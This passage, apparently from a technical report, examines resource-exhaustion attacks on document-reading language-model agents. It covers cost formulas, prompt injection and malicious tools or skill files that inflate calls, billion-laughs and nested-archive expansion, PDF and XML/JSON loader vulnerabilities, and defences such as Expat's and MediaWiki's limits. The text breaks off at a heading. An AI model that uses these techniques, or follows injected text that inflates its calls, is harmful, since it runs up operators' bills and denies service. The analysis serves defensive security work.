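# Resource-exhaustion attacks on language-model agents that process untrusted documents

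## How agents that read documents spend tokens and money

A resource-exhaustion attack makes a computer system use more processing time, memory or money than its work requires, until the system slows down, stops or runs up a bill its owner cannot accept. Such attacks are much older than language models, but they can also target agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. When it reads web pages, files or search results, text written by strangers can affect how much it reads, how long its answers are and how many times it repeats the loop. The operator usually pays for all of this.

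### One run, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare the warranty terms on four suppliers' websites. The model only reads and writes text, so the host, the software that runs the agent, assembles each model input and carries out the tool calls. The host first puts together the context, which is all the text it sends to the model in one call. At this point the context contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's question. The model responds with a short request to fetch the first supplier's page. The host fetches the page, adds its text to the context and calls the model again. Text that a tool sends back is called a tool return. With the first page in its context, the model requests the second, and so on. After the fourth page, it writes the comparison. Because this output contains no tool request, the host ends the run and shows the user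 the answer.

A model keeps no memory between calls. For the fifth call to use the first page, either the host must send that page again or the provider (the company that runs the model and charges for it) must store the conversation and add it to the model's input. The bill can be the same in both cases. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks through tools, points out that both designs can carry earlier tool returns into later billable input. Retained text is earlier content that the model receives again on later calls, and an agent can hardly do without it.

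The model's output also determines whether the agent makes another call, and that output depends on whatever text the context contains. The host can set a budget of tokens, calls or money for the run. Without a budget, little stops the loop before the context reaches the largest size the model accepts.

### Tokens, prices and memory

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and providers charge by the token. The number of tokens in a text depends on the model. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the company's newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than its older ones. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, typically five times as much, partly because a model can process input tokens together but must produce output tokens one at a time. Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's larger models, costs $4 per million input tokens and $20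 per million output tokens.

Many current models work through a problem in reasoning tokens before they answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* notes that these tokens take up space in the context and are billed as output, although customers cannot see them. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, counts 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer as about 3,300 billed output tokens. An output cap, the maximum number of tokens a model may generate in one call, limits this expense, but the caps are high. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists a cap of 128,000 tokens for the model of that name.

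Long inputs also occupy memory. For every token in the context, each layer of the model computes sets of numbers, called keys and values, that it uses to produce later tokens. The server stores these in its processors' memory, in what is called the KV cache, because recomputing them for each new token would require much more computation. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. Open models of about 70 billion parameters commonly have 80 layers and eight pairs of keys and values per layer, each 128 numbers long at two bytes a number. At that size, one token takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, so a context of 13,800 tokens needs about 4.5 gigabytes and one of 125,000 tokens needs about 41. Other requests cannot use that memory while the request runs.

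Providers also offer a discount on cached input. If a call begins with the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse its earlier work on that text and charge less for it. On Opus 5.5, reading from this cache costs $0.20 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal input price. Storing text there for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens, a quarter more than the normal price. Cached tokens still take up space in the context.

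### What a run costs

The charge for a run is the sum of the charges for its calls:

C = Σ (pᵢ × r_in + oᵢ × r_out), for i = 1 to N

Here pᵢ and oᵢ are the input and output tokens of call i, r_in and r_out are the prices per input and output token, and N is the number of calls. Zhang and colleagues use the same sum, but their prices may differ from call to call. If a provider discounts cached input, the sum needs another term for those tokens at their own rate. OpenAI also multiplies each category of tokens by its rate and adds the results. Some tools have a separate fee. Anthropic, for example, charges $10 per 1,000 web searches in addition to the price of the tokens.

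The table shows the cost of the warranty run on Opus 5.5 without caching. It assumes 3,000 tokens in total for the instructions, tool descriptions and question, 200 for each tool request, and 600 for the final answer. It also assumes 2,500 tokens per page, the figure Anthropic's *Pricing* gives for an average web page.

| Call | New text in the context | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
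| 1 | Instructions, tools, question | 3,000 | 200 | $0.0160 |
| 2 | First request and page | 5,700 | 200 | $0.0268 |
| 3 | Second request and page | 8,400 | 200 | $0.0376 |
| 4 | Third request and page | 11,100 | 200 | $0.0484 |
| 5 | Fourth request and page | 13,800 | 600 | $0.0672 |
| Total | | 42,000 | 1,400 | $0.1960 |

The four pages together contain 10,000 tokens, but the user pays for 42,000 tokens of input. If every call reads the earlier text from the cache and adds the new text to it, the total cost falls to about $0.10.

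### What an attacker can raise

The formula shows which quantities an attacker can try to increase. Zhang and colleagues name three: the length of each call's input, the length of its output and the number of calls. Agents that work in parallel add a fourth.

An attacker can increase an agent's input tokens with just a long text. Suppose a research paper of 125,000 tokens, Anthropic's figure for a 500-kilobyte PDF, replaces the first supplier's page. The paper is present in four of the five calls and adds 490,000 input tokens, or $1.96, which brings the cost of the run to $2.16. The amplification factor, meaning resource use under attack divided by a stated baseline, is 11 against the ordinary run in the table. Caching would reduce the added cost to about $0.69. If the agent fetched the paper last, the paper would be billed only once.

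Longer prompts can also raise the price per token. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens for short contexts and $20 for long ones, and Anthropic's small model Haiku 5.5 becomes five times as expensive per token once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. A document that pushes a call over such a threshold also makes the rest of the context more expensive.

Long output is the fastest way to run up a large charge in a single call. GPT-5.6 Sol has the same input and output prices as Opus 5.5, so an answer that reaches its 128,000-token cap costs $2.56, about thirteen times as much as the whole warranty run. Making more calls raises the cost more slowly at first. If the agent fetches nineteen average pages instead of four and makes twenty calls, the run costs $2.38. Four times as many calls cost about twelve times as much because total input grows roughly with the square of the number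 of calls, as long as the host retains everything.

An agent creates parallel branches when it hands parts of its task to sub-agents, which are other agents it starts for that purpose. Each sub-agent has its own context and makes its own series of calls, and the bill covers all of them. Ten sub-agents with runs of the same size cost ten times as much as one, and because they run at the same time, the operator has less opportunity to notice the spending. If sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, the number of branches multiplies with each level.

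These costs are small for a single run but add up because companies run agents many times. An operator with 10,000 warranty runs a day pays $1,960 daily, and would pay about $21,600 if every run read the long paper instead of the first page.

### Denial of service and denial of wallet

A denial-of-service attack prevents legitimate users from using a system or makes them wait for it. A denial-of-wallet attack harms the victim by running up a bill, whether or not the service stops. The term comes from cloud computing. Zhang and colleagues trace its formal definition to work by Kelly and others on serverless computing, where customers pay for the processing they use. Such a service can add capacity under load, so it may stay up throughout the attack while its owner is charged for the extra processing.

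Which of the two harms occurs depends largely on how the victim has set up the agent. An operator who rents a model by the token pays for the extra tokens, while the provider has to supply the memory. An operator who runs the model on its own machines pays no per-token charge, but a few very long requests can fill the KV cache and delay everyone else's requests. The harm also depends on whether the session has a spending limit. Zhang and colleagues observe that an attack can use up the limit and interrupt the task, whereas without a limit the costs continue. A limit is still worth having, although interrupting the task may be enough for the attacker.

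### Instructions inside documents

A language model receives its context as one sequence of tokens. Labels mark which parts come from the user and which from tools, and developers train models to respect them, but neither the labels nor the training guarantees that a model will treat a web page purely as information. Attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection, placing instructions in content that the agent reads so that the model treats them as if its user had given them. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the prompt.

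Injected instructions can raise an agent's costs, for instance by getting it to fetch further pages or write at length. A long document also costs money to process, even if the model ignores its contents. Much other text can raise costs by influencing what the agent does without giving it a recognisable order. Zhang and colleagues stress that a tool return can have the correct format, suit the task and comply with content rules while it drives up the cost, and that the agent may still be working on the user's task. Filters that look for hijacked goals can therefore miss attacks that raise costs.

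### Four attacker positions

An attacker who can only publish a page or send a file has the least access. The text is fixed before the run begins, the agent may never retrieve it, and the host may shorten it before the model reads it. An uncompromised tool returns the text as one result among others.

The operator of a tool controls everything it returns. In the threat model of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker runs or has compromised a remote tool that the agent is already allowed to call, such as a server connected through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools). The attacker does not need a password, access to the victim's files or control over the model. In their worked example, the user wants a report on data breaches, a search tool returns a notice that partial matches continue on the next page, and the agent calls the tool again.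 Unlike someone who writes a fixed document, the operator can see whether the agent calls again and adapt the next response. The operator of a website that composes a new page for every visit is somewhere between the two.

A skill file is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that someone installs so that an agent can handle a certain kind of task. As with a remote tool, the victim has to accept the file before an attacker can use it. Unlike a tool's output, which is meant as data, a skill file is meant to be followed. The host can load it as guidance, often before the agent has read any outside material, and can load it again in later runs. Clawdrain, an attack that Zhang and colleagues discuss, used a skill with a hidden harmful purpose in a realistic installation of the agent software OpenClaw.

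Finally, the attacker can be the user, who writes the prompts and decides how many to send. ThinkTrap, another attack in the survey, used prompts to draw long outputs from commercial models. A user who pays by the token harms only themselves, so an attack by the user matters mainly where someone else pays, as with a free chatbot or a company's customer service.

A result for one attack position is weak evidence about another because the obstacles differ. A prompt that makes a model write without end when it comes from the user may have no effect in the middle of a web page, since the model has been trained to give the user's words more weight. An attack that adapts to each call needs a tool and cannot work from a static file. An attack that works from a document is more likely to carry over to a malicious tool, because the tool can return any text a document could contain. Even then, the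 host may treat the two differently, for example by summarising web pages but passing on other tools' output in full.

### The OWASP category

Security practitioners call these attacks "unbounded consumption", a term from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose lists of common software risks many companies use as checklists. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the last of ten entries in OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications, describes the weakness as letting users conduct "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where an inference is one run of the model. The consequences it lists include denial of service, economic loss and theft of a model through mass queries. One of its examples is denial of wallet, in which attackers start a high volume of operations. This description fits the fourth position but poorly fits an attacker who writes a document,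 because that attacker sends no requests. OWASP recommends limiting requests per user, but such a limit would not detect a single request that grows from five calls to twenty.

The next edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications is dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026) and now ranks unbounded consumption sixth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Invicti, a security company that sells testing tools and so has an interest in the subject, reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the entry's emphasis has shifted from denial of service to cost asymmetry, in which the attacker spends almost nothing and the victim spends a great deal. The entry also mentions reasoning models and chains of tools as multipliers, and calls for controls that count tokens as well as requests.

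The higher rank is evidence of practitioners' concern more than of damage. OWASP based three quarters of the ranking on a vote among practitioners and one quarter on 6,639 recorded incidents, and Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) attributes this entry's rise to the voters. The list is limited to models used as components of an application. For models that have tools and act on their own, OWASP refers readers to a separate list for agents, so an agent that reads documents falls under both.

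## How nested definitions multiply text

In the warranty example, an attacker had to supply every token of the long paper that replaced a supplier's page. A much smaller file can have the same effect if the host's software lengthens it before the model reads anything. Many formats let an author define a piece of text once and refer to it by name. A program that reads the file replaces each reference with the text, a step called expansion. This step requires no model or injected instruction. The software follows the rules of the format, so someone who can only supply a file can control how much text it produces.

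### The billion laughs attack

The best-known attack of this kind, billion laughs, targets XML parsers, the programs that read XML files and turn them into data. Web feeds, office files and many business systems use XML for structured documents. An XML file can define entities, which are named pieces of text. The attack file defines ten of them. The first contains the word "lol", and each of the other nine consists of ten references to the one before it. The body of the document refers once to the last entity.

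The parser replaces that reference with ten more, then replaces those with a hundred, and after nine rounds it has a billion copies of "lol". The file is smaller than a kilobyte, but the expanded text takes up almost three gigabytes, an amplification factor of about three million. Researchers had reported the problem by 2002, when few computers had that much memory.

If a base text has s tokens and each of d levels of definitions refers b times to the level below it, the text expands to s × bᵈ tokens. Each new level adds one short line to the file but multiplies the expanded size by b, so the expanded size grows exponentially with the length of the file.

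An attack on an agent can use far fewer levels. A base text of 20 tokens with five levels of ten references expands to 20 × 10⁵, or 2 million tokens. At Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens, one call with that text would cost $8. Many models do not accept that much text at once, and with those the host has to cut the text or the call fails. Four levels give 200,000 tokens. If a four-level file, which needs only a few hundred characters, replaced the first page in the warranty run, four of the five calls would include the expanded text, and the run would cost $3.16 more than its usual $0.20.

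Some parsers avoid this growth by storing each definition once and keeping references as pointers to it. The configuration format YAML is designed to work this way, but a widely used YAML parser for the programming language Go made copies instead. In 2019 this exposed Kubernetes, software that manages clusters of servers, to the same attack. Pointers save the parser's memory, but they do not help a host that writes the whole structure out as text for a model, because doing so replaces every pointer with a full copy of the definition.

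### Other forms of growth

A parser that rejects nested definitions can still be vulnerable to quadratic growth if a file contains one long definition and many references to it. If the file has n characters, half in the definition and half in references of r characters each, the expanded text has (n/2) × (n/(2r)) = n²/(4r) characters, so doubling the file size quadruples the expanded text. A file of 100,000 characters with four-character references expands to 625 million characters. This attack needs a larger file than the billion laughs attack, but a filter that looks for nesting won't detect it.

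A definition that refers to itself has no finite expansion. Several definitions can also form a cycle, as when A refers to B and B refers back to A. A program that expands such definitions writes text until its memory is full, or runs forever if the cycle adds no text. The XML standard forbids cycles among entities. Template languages often allow them, because a template that calls itself is useful for printing a tree of folders or comments.

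Deep nesting can crash a parser without producing much text. This can happen with a long chain in which each definition refers to just one other. Many parsers handle a reference with a function that calls itself, and each unfinished call takes up space on the stack, a region of memory with a fixed maximum size. The space needed grows in proportion to the depth of the chain. *xml security*, a page by the developers of the widely used XML parser Expat, lists a crash from deep recursion that they fixed in release 2.7.0.

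Template languages, which programs use to fill standard texts with data, usually have loops as well. The length of a loop's output is the length of its body times the number of iterations. If the template writes that number in digits, adding a zero to the end makes the output ten times as long. With k nested loops of m iterations each, the template produces mᵏ copies of the innermost text.

Compressed archives can also nest. The compression method that most zip files use can shrink data by a factor of at most 1,032, but an archive can contain other archives, and the factors multiply. A file called 42.zip, which has circulated since at least 2001, is 42 kilobytes long and holds five layers of archives in sets of 16. The innermost layer has 16⁵, or about a million, files of 4.3 gigabytes each, for a total of 4.5 petabytes. The file harms only software that keeps opening the archives it finds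 inside, as virus scanners do. An archive can also exceed the factor of 1,032 in a single layer if its entries overlap, so that many listed files draw on the same compressed data. The unpacked size then grows quadratically with the size of the archive, and a 42-kilobyte archive unpacks to 5.4 gigabytes. Some archives unpack to a copy of themselves, so a scanner that opens every layer never finishes.

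### Calculating the size before expanding

If the definitions contain no cycles, conditions or loops, a program can work out the expanded size without expanding anything. The size of an item is the length of its own text plus the sizes of the items it refers to, counted once for every reference:

S(x) = t(x) + Σ c(x, y) × S(y)

Here t(x) is the length of x's own text and c(x, y) is the number of times x refers to y. The program starts with items that refer to nothing and works upwards, so it calculates each size only once. The table shows this calculation for an invented contract, with lengths in tokens.

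| Item | Own text | Refers to | Expanded size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 20 | nothing | 20 |
| Clause | 30 | Address × 2 | 30 + 40 = 70 |
| Schedule | 50 | Clause × 10, Address × 5 | 50 + 700 + 100 = 850 |
| Annex | 40 | Schedule × 20 | 40 + 17,000 = 17,040 |
| Document | 100 | Annex × 10, Schedule × 3 | 100 + 170,400 + 2,550 = 173,050 |

The file contains 240 tokens of text and 50 references, and it expands to 173,050 tokens. Calculating the expanded size takes five short sums for this file and ten for the billion laughs file, because the work depends on the number of definitions and references, not the size of the expanded text. Some virus scanners apply the same principle to nested archives by following only one of the identical files in a layer.

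The sum is exact for characters or bytes but a close estimate for tokens, because a tokenizer may combine the end of one piece and the start of the next into a single token.

The check must detect cycles, or it will never finish. It usually does this by following the references and rejecting the file if it reaches an item whose size is still being worked out. A very deep chain of references can exhaust the checker's stack, just as it would the parser's. The total can also overflow a fixed-length integer and wrap round to a small number, which would let the worst files through, so the checker should stop adding once the total passes the limit. Integer overflows are common in mature code. Expat's *Changes* (2026) lists fixes for nine in the June 2026 release alone, although none was in a calculation of this kind.

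The calculation can still work with conditions and simple loops. For a condition, the checker can count the longer of the two alternatives to get an upper bound. For a loop with a fixed number of rounds, it can multiply the length of one round's output by the number of rounds. The method fails for a general-purpose template language, where the number of rounds can depend on earlier results and a template can call itself. Such a language is usually Turing-complete, meaning that it can express any computation a computer can carry out. O'Connor (2026), in *CBCL*, draws on security research which holds that nobody can fully validate input in such a language in advance.

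If a template language can express any computation, no checker can determine the expanded size of every template, because it would first have to determine whether each expansion ends. This is the halting problem. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a template that runs the checker's procedure on the template's own text, stops if the answer is "never ends", and loops forever if the answer is "ends". The checker would be wrong about that template whichever answer it gave.

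This result rules out only a test that gives the right answer for every template. A checker can still accept the templates it can prove small and reject the rest, though it will reject some harmless ones. A program can also start expanding any template and stop at a fixed size or time limit.

### Depth limits and size limits

Limiting how deeply definitions may nest works against cycles and against chains that exhaust the stack, but it does little against exponential growth, because b references per definition and a maximum depth of d still allow bᵈ copies. With two references per definition, a limit of 100 levels allows 2¹⁰⁰ copies, or about 10³⁰. A limit of five levels still allows 100,000 copies when each definition has ten references, and 10¹⁵ when each has a thousand.

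| Form | Growth | Effect of a depth limit | Effect of a limit on total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested definitions | s × bᵈ | Weak unless b is limited too | Stops it |
| One long definition, many references | n²/4r | None | Stops it |
| Cycle | No end | Stops a single chain; a branching cycle can still grow to bᵈ | Stops it if each round adds text |
| Deep chain | Stack use proportional to depth | Stops it | None |
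| Loop in a template | Body × rounds | None | Stops it if the loop writes text |
| Nested archives | s × bᵈ | Weak unless b is limited too | Stops it |

A limit on total output covers most of the cases in the table because it restricts the amount of text, which causes the harm regardless of how the text was produced. The program has to count during the expansion and stop at the limit, because if it measures only the finished text, it has already used the memory. Cycles and loops that write nothing need a limit on steps or time, and deep chains still need a depth limit.

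Other designs limit the number of substitutions. Progress' *ENTITY-EXPANSION-LIMIT attribute*, part of the manual for a business programming language, gives a default limit of 50,000 entity substitutions per document. This stops the billion laughs attack early, but the limit applies regardless of how long each entity is. In the smaller example with a base text of 20 tokens, roughly 45,000 of the 50,000 substitutions would produce the base text, or about 900,000 tokens. With a base text of 10,000 characters, the same limit would allow hundreds of megabytes.

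### How Expat limits amplification

Expat's developers chose to limit the parser's output to a certain multiple of its input. The parser's maintainer, Pipping (2021), in *CVE-2013-0340 "Billion Laughs" fixed in Expat 2.4.0*, traces the idea to a June 2020 exchange with Nick Wellnhofer, another XML developer, who had concluded that this was the most sensible check. Pipping doubted the idea for several days before adopting it. The limit does not depend on how the attacker arranges the definitions, and Pipping reports that it covers all known variants.

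The manual for release 2.8.4, from August 2026, gives the formula that Expat uses:

amplification = (direct + indirect) / direct

"Direct" is the number of bytes the parser has read from the main document so far, and "indirect" is the number it has added by expanding entities and reading external files of definitions. By default, Expat stops with an error if the ratio exceeds 100, but only after the total output has reached 8 MiB (about 8.4 million bytes). The change log shows no new default in the two releases since, the latest on 5 October 2026.

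The threshold exists because small, harmless files often have very high ratios, for instance when a short document refers to a large standard set of definitions. The manual reports harmless small files that reached ratios of 15,000 overall and 30,000 partway through parsing. It also advises against a threshold below 4 MiB, because that would break files in DITA 1.3, a format for technical documentation.

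With these settings, the billion laughs file exceeds a ratio of 100 almost at once, but Expat stops it only at 8 MiB, less than 0.3% of its full expansion. Expat stops the 100,000-character file with one long definition at the same point, before it reaches 625 million characters. Python's *bpo-44394*, a documentation change, also describes Expat 2.4.1 and later as safe from both attacks. The documentation kept its warnings for Python's XML modules because Python may use the operating system's version of Expat. An operator therefore has to check which version is running.

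These limits are better suited to protecting a parser's memory than to limiting what an agent spends on tokens. At about four bytes per token, 8 MiB of text is 2.1 million tokens, so the five-level example with 2 million tokens could pass through Expat without triggering the protection. The ratio also lets a larger file produce more text. A one-megabyte file can grow to about 100 megabytes, or 25 million tokens, before the parser rejects it. A host that passes expanded XML to a model needs its own, much lower limit.

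The size of the output doesn't fully measure the parser's work either. The operating system FreeBSD includes Expat, and its notes on an update to the parser describe a document of about 250 KiB that made Expat allocate about 800 MiB of memory, roughly 3,300 times the document's size. Expat has therefore limited memory separately since release 2.7.2. Once it has allocated 64 MiB, it rejects a document if the allocated memory exceeds 100 times the bytes read.

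Processing time can grow even when output and memory use stay small. The Expat change log for May and August 2026 describes faults in how the parser compared and looked up attributes, the named values attached to an XML element. These operations took time proportional to the square of the input size, so a moderately large file could keep a processor busy for a long time. According to both entries, compression around the XML can make the attacker's file much smaller. Neither of Expat's amplification limits addresses this, so the developers had to replace the slow procedures. The fixes came about five years after the billion laughs protection, which suggests that a host should also limit a parser's running time, however good the parser's own checks are.

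### How MediaWiki limits templates

MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, faces the same problem with documents that anyone can edit. A wiki page can include templates, which can include other templates and select different text depending on conditions. MediaWiki therefore cannot rely on a simple sum calculated in advance, so it counts the text as it expands the templates.

MediaWiki combines several limits on template expansion. *MainConfigSchema.php*, the file of default settings for version 1.43.3, allows templates to nest 100 levels deep and sets the same limit for the depth of expansion in general. According to a comment in the file, each template adds two levels to the stack of the programming language PHP, and a common debugging tool stops programs at 256 levels. A hundred nested templates use 200 levels, so the depth limit is meant to protect the stack, not to control size. Expanding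 a page may also involve at most a million nodes, the small units into which the software divides the page, which limits the work even when the templates produce little text. Functions that take a lot of computation, such as counting the pages in a category, are limited to 100 calls per page.

MediaWiki limits expanded size to 2 megabytes by default. In a comment on Wikimedia Phabricator, the project's issue tracker, an editor of the Chinese Wikipedia calls the limit very important as a defence against denial of service but objects to how the software calculates the size. MediaWiki adds up the sizes of all expanded templates, including those inside other templates. If page A includes B, and B only includes C, the size of C is counted twice. The total therefore exceeds the true size of the page, often by a factor of two in this editor's experience. This errs on the safe side for security,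 but a page that uses many templates as thin wrappers around others may reach the limit with only one megabyte of text.

The limit also affects editors in their ordinary work. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Increase the « Post‐expand include size » process up to 2.5 MB*, a request to raise the limit by a quarter, was still open in May 2026. According to the request, more and more pages exceed the limit. One commenter asks why it should be 2.5 megabytes and not 2,500, and argues for making slow software faster instead of raising limits. No measurement determines the right limit, which depends on how many legitimate pages the operator is willing to break.

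When Expat reaches its limit, it returns an error, so the calling program can detect that it doesn't have a complete document. Under MediaWiki's older depth limit of 40 levels, some templates produced wrong results and continued with no sign of failure, according to *Avoiding MediaWiki expansion depth limit*, an essay by volunteer Wikipedia editors. A human reader may notice that the page is broken, but an agent that receives its text may treat the wrong result as fact.

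Even 2 megabytes is a lot for an agent. It is about half a million tokens, which cost $2 in each Opus 5.5 call that includes the page.

### Rejecting dangerous definitions in CBCL

A designer who can choose the input language can avoid much of this. Software agents can exchange messages in CBCL, the Common Business Communication Language. It has eight basic message types, including "tell" and "ask", and agents can define new types at run time and teach them to each other. A new type is a template that turns a short message into a longer one built from the basic types, and a named collection of these templates is called a dialect. An attacker here is another agent, which can send the receiver new rules for expansion as well as messages, unlike the author of a passive document.

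O'Connor deliberately limits the template language. A template can insert arguments, choose between a finite number of alternatives and put pieces in sequence, but it cannot loop. The software expands each template in a single pass, without expanding the result again. One level therefore cannot multiply the output of another, and expansion time grows only in proportion to the length of the template and its arguments.

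Before an agent installs a dialect, the software rejects it if any template refers to itself, directly or through others. It also compares the dialect's declared resource limits with fixed maximums of 64 levels of nesting, 8,192 characters of expanded text and 1,000 milliseconds of checking time. A dialect can declare lower limits. One of O'Connor's examples, a dialect for tracking shipments, sets them at 16 levels and 4,096 characters. Dialects also cannot redefine the basic message types. After installation, the software enforces the limits by checking depth, accumulated size and elapsed time at each step of an expansion.

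In O'Connor's tests, the software refused to install a template that contained two references to itself, and a pair of templates that referred to each other. It stopped a template partway through when it produced more text than its dialect allowed, and returned an error when a message's nested layers reached the depth limit. These tests cover only a handful of constructed cases, but O'Connor also proved that the method for detecting cycles finds every cycle and raises no false alarms. The proof is written in Lean, a system in which a computer verifies each step of a mathematical proof, and applies to a model of the software. The faster version, written in Rust, follows the same method, and its parser has been tested against a program generated from the proofs.

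The checks are fast. On an Apple M4 processor, checking a full dialect for self-reference took a median of 1.83 microseconds. Expanding a nested message under the limits took 185 nanoseconds, and checking that a dialect leaves the basic types unchanged took 21 nanoseconds. Reading and fully checking a new definition took 1.03 microseconds, less than the self-reference check alone, presumably because that benchmark used a smaller definition. Even a slow check would add little to the time a message spends on the network. However, these figures are for ordinary dialects, and checking time can grow with the square of a dialect's length. At that rate, a dialect a thousand times longer could take almost two seconds to check, so the limit on checking time is needed.

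CBCL's restrictions make it less expressive. A template cannot add up the items on an invoice or flatten a list of arbitrary depth, so agents that need to do so must use ordinary program code, which the language's guarantees do not cover. An attacker could also send a stream of small, valid dialects, which O'Connor leaves to separate limits on how often an agent accepts them. The largest permitted expansion is about 2,000 tokens, which would cost less than a cent on Opus 5.5. The guarantees also do not cover what a tool or a model does with a short, valid request after the software has delivered it.

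## Expansion in document loaders, templates and instruction files

CBCL's designer could choose a safe input language, but an agent's host usually has to accept PDFs, web pages and data files in whatever form they arrive. Several programs process each file before its text reaches the model. Many hosts get these programs from public toolkits such as LlamaIndex and LangChain, which connect language models to documents. A toolkit's document loader, or reader, turns a file or website into plain text. A fault in a popular loader exposes every agent that uses it on untrusted files.

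### From the file to the model's input

Suppose one of the suppliers in the warranty example publishes its terms as a PDF. The host downloads the file, decompresses the data inside it and extracts the text. If the supplier lists further pages, a crawler may download those too. The host then cuts the text into passages and may send them to an embedding model, which converts each passage into numbers so the host can search for it later. The host inserts the text into a prompt template, a standard text with gaps, and a tokenizer turns the result into tokens for the model. Coding agents, which write and run software, often add instruction files from the project they are working on.

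| Step | What the software does | What an attacker can exhaust | When the harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpacking | Decompresses archives and data inside PDFs | Memory, processor time | Before the model call |
| Parsing | Works out the structure of XML or JSON | Memory, the stack | Before the call; longer text also adds tokens |
| Crawling | Downloads the pages that a file lists | Connections, time, the stack | Before the call; the pages can also add tokens |
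| Splitting and indexing | Cuts text into passages and converts them for search | Processor time, embedding tokens | Before the agent's model sees the text |
| Filling a template | Combines text and instructions into one input | Processor time, memory, tokens | Before and during the call |
| Importing instruction files | Replaces a reference with another file's text | Tokens | In every call that includes the text |

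A token budget does not protect a host from crashing while it opens a PDF. Such a crash uses no tokens, but it leaves the user without an answer and stops any other runs in the same process.

### Compressed data in PDFs

A PDF stores most of its content in streams, which are usually compressed blocks of data. The file specifies a decompression method, or filter, for each stream, and can list several for the PDF reader to apply in sequence. The most common filter, FlateDecode, uses the same compression as most zip files and can expand data up to 1,032 times, so two passes can expand it about a million times. In theory, a one-kilobyte stream with two of these filters could fill a gigabyte of memory.

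*CVE-2025-55197* (2025), an entry in GitLab's database of security faults, describes such an attack on pypdf, a free Python library for reading PDFs. A series of FlateDecode filters on a stream can exhaust the computer's memory. For most streams, this happens only when a program accesses the stream. But pypdf needs the cross-reference stream, an index used to find everything else in the file, to open a PDF. Filters placed there therefore threaten even a host that only counts pages. *PYSEC-2026-1830* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of faults in open-source software, gives release 6.0.0 as the fix.

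Another filter, LZWDecode, let a single stream take up as much as 1 GB when a program parsed a page. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1832* (2026), the developers changed its default limit to match the one for zlib, the library that handles FlateDecode data. A PDF can contain many streams, so a limit on each stream does not limit the whole file.

In April 2026 the developers fixed two faults that involve large declared numbers, both in release 6.10.2. GitLab's *GHSA-x284-j5p8-9c5p* (2026) describes a PDF that exhausts memory by declaring very large dimensions for an image. At three bytes per pixel, an image of 100,000 by 100,000 pixels needs 30 gigabytes, and the attacker only has to write two numbers. In GitLab's *GHSA-7gw9-cf7v-778f* (2026), the large numbers are in the settings for the predictor, which the PDF reader uses to rebuild rows of compressed data. A PDF reader should check such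 numbers before it reserves memory for them, because a limit on decompressed data may come too late.

An attacker can trigger all four pypdf faults with only a passive file. The PDF may contain almost no text, so a host that estimates the danger from the number of extracted tokens would miss the attack.

### XML and JSON readers

A sitemap is an XML file that lists a website's pages for crawlers. NVD's *CVE-2025-3225 Detail* (2025), the US government's record of the fault, describes a billion laughs attack on LlamaIndex's sitemap parser, in which a malicious sitemap exhausts memory and may crash the system. The attacker controls the sitemap and needs no access to the victim's machine. *CVE-2025-3225*, by the security company Miggo, traces the fault to a standard Python function for reading XML, which LlamaIndex applied to text from outside sources. LlamaIndex's readers for PubMed, a database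 of medical papers, and for the payment company Stripe's documentation used the same function.

LlamaIndex's change log lists the fix under release 0.12.29, from April 2025. The developers switched three reader packages to defusedxml, a Python library that by default rejects any XML file that defines its own entities. Sitemaps don't need such definitions, so the stricter parser should break very few legitimate files.

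Python's standard XML function uses Expat, whose newer versions should stop this attack at about 8 MiB. LlamaIndex's developers could not know which version each user had, so they were still right to replace the function.

The public records disagree about which LlamaIndex versions were affected. GitLab's *CVE-2025-3225* (2025) includes versions from 0.10.0 onwards, while OSV's *CVE-2025-3225* (2025) starts at 0.12.21. GitLab and Miggo list only the package of readers for research papers, although LlamaIndex fixed its web readers at the same time. A security scanner that relies on GitLab's entry could miss an old web reader. The advisories appeared in July, three months after the fix.

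A deeply nested file could crash LlamaIndex's reader for JSON, a common format for structured data. JSON allows lists inside lists, and the reader handled each level with a function that called itself. GitLab's *CVE-2025-5472* (2025) attributes the crash to this design and to the lack of a depth check. By default, Python raises an error at about 1,000 unfinished calls. A file can reach that depth with 1,000 opening and 1,000 closing brackets, or two kilobytes of text. The host program can catch the error and skip the file; otherwise, the process crashes.

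Release 0.12.38 fixed the reader in May 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-5302* (2025) lists the same weakness under a second number and links to the same code change, so counting advisories would overstate the number of separate faults. A depth limit is a suitable fix for the crash because JSON has no references and parsing alone cannot multiply its text.

The text can still grow after parsing if the host rewrites the JSON for the model. Some programs print each value with the names of all the objects that enclose it, so that the model can tell where the value belongs. Suppose 1,000 values of three tokens each lie inside 100 nested objects whose names have five tokens each. Ignoring punctuation, the file contains 3,500 tokens. The rewritten version repeats 500 tokens of names before every value, so it contains 503,000 tokens, about 144 times as many. A depth limit of 100 would allow this, and nothing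 would crash, but the operator would pay for all the tokens.

Splitting text into passages can also take longer than the text's length suggests. Until release 0.12.29, a sentence splitter in LlamaIndex removed pieces one by one from the front of a Python list. Python moves all the remaining pieces forward after each removal, so 100,000 pieces require about five billion moves. The developers listed the change as an ordinary fix, but an attacker could have exploited the slow step by supplying a text with a great many short pieces.

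### Crawling linked pages

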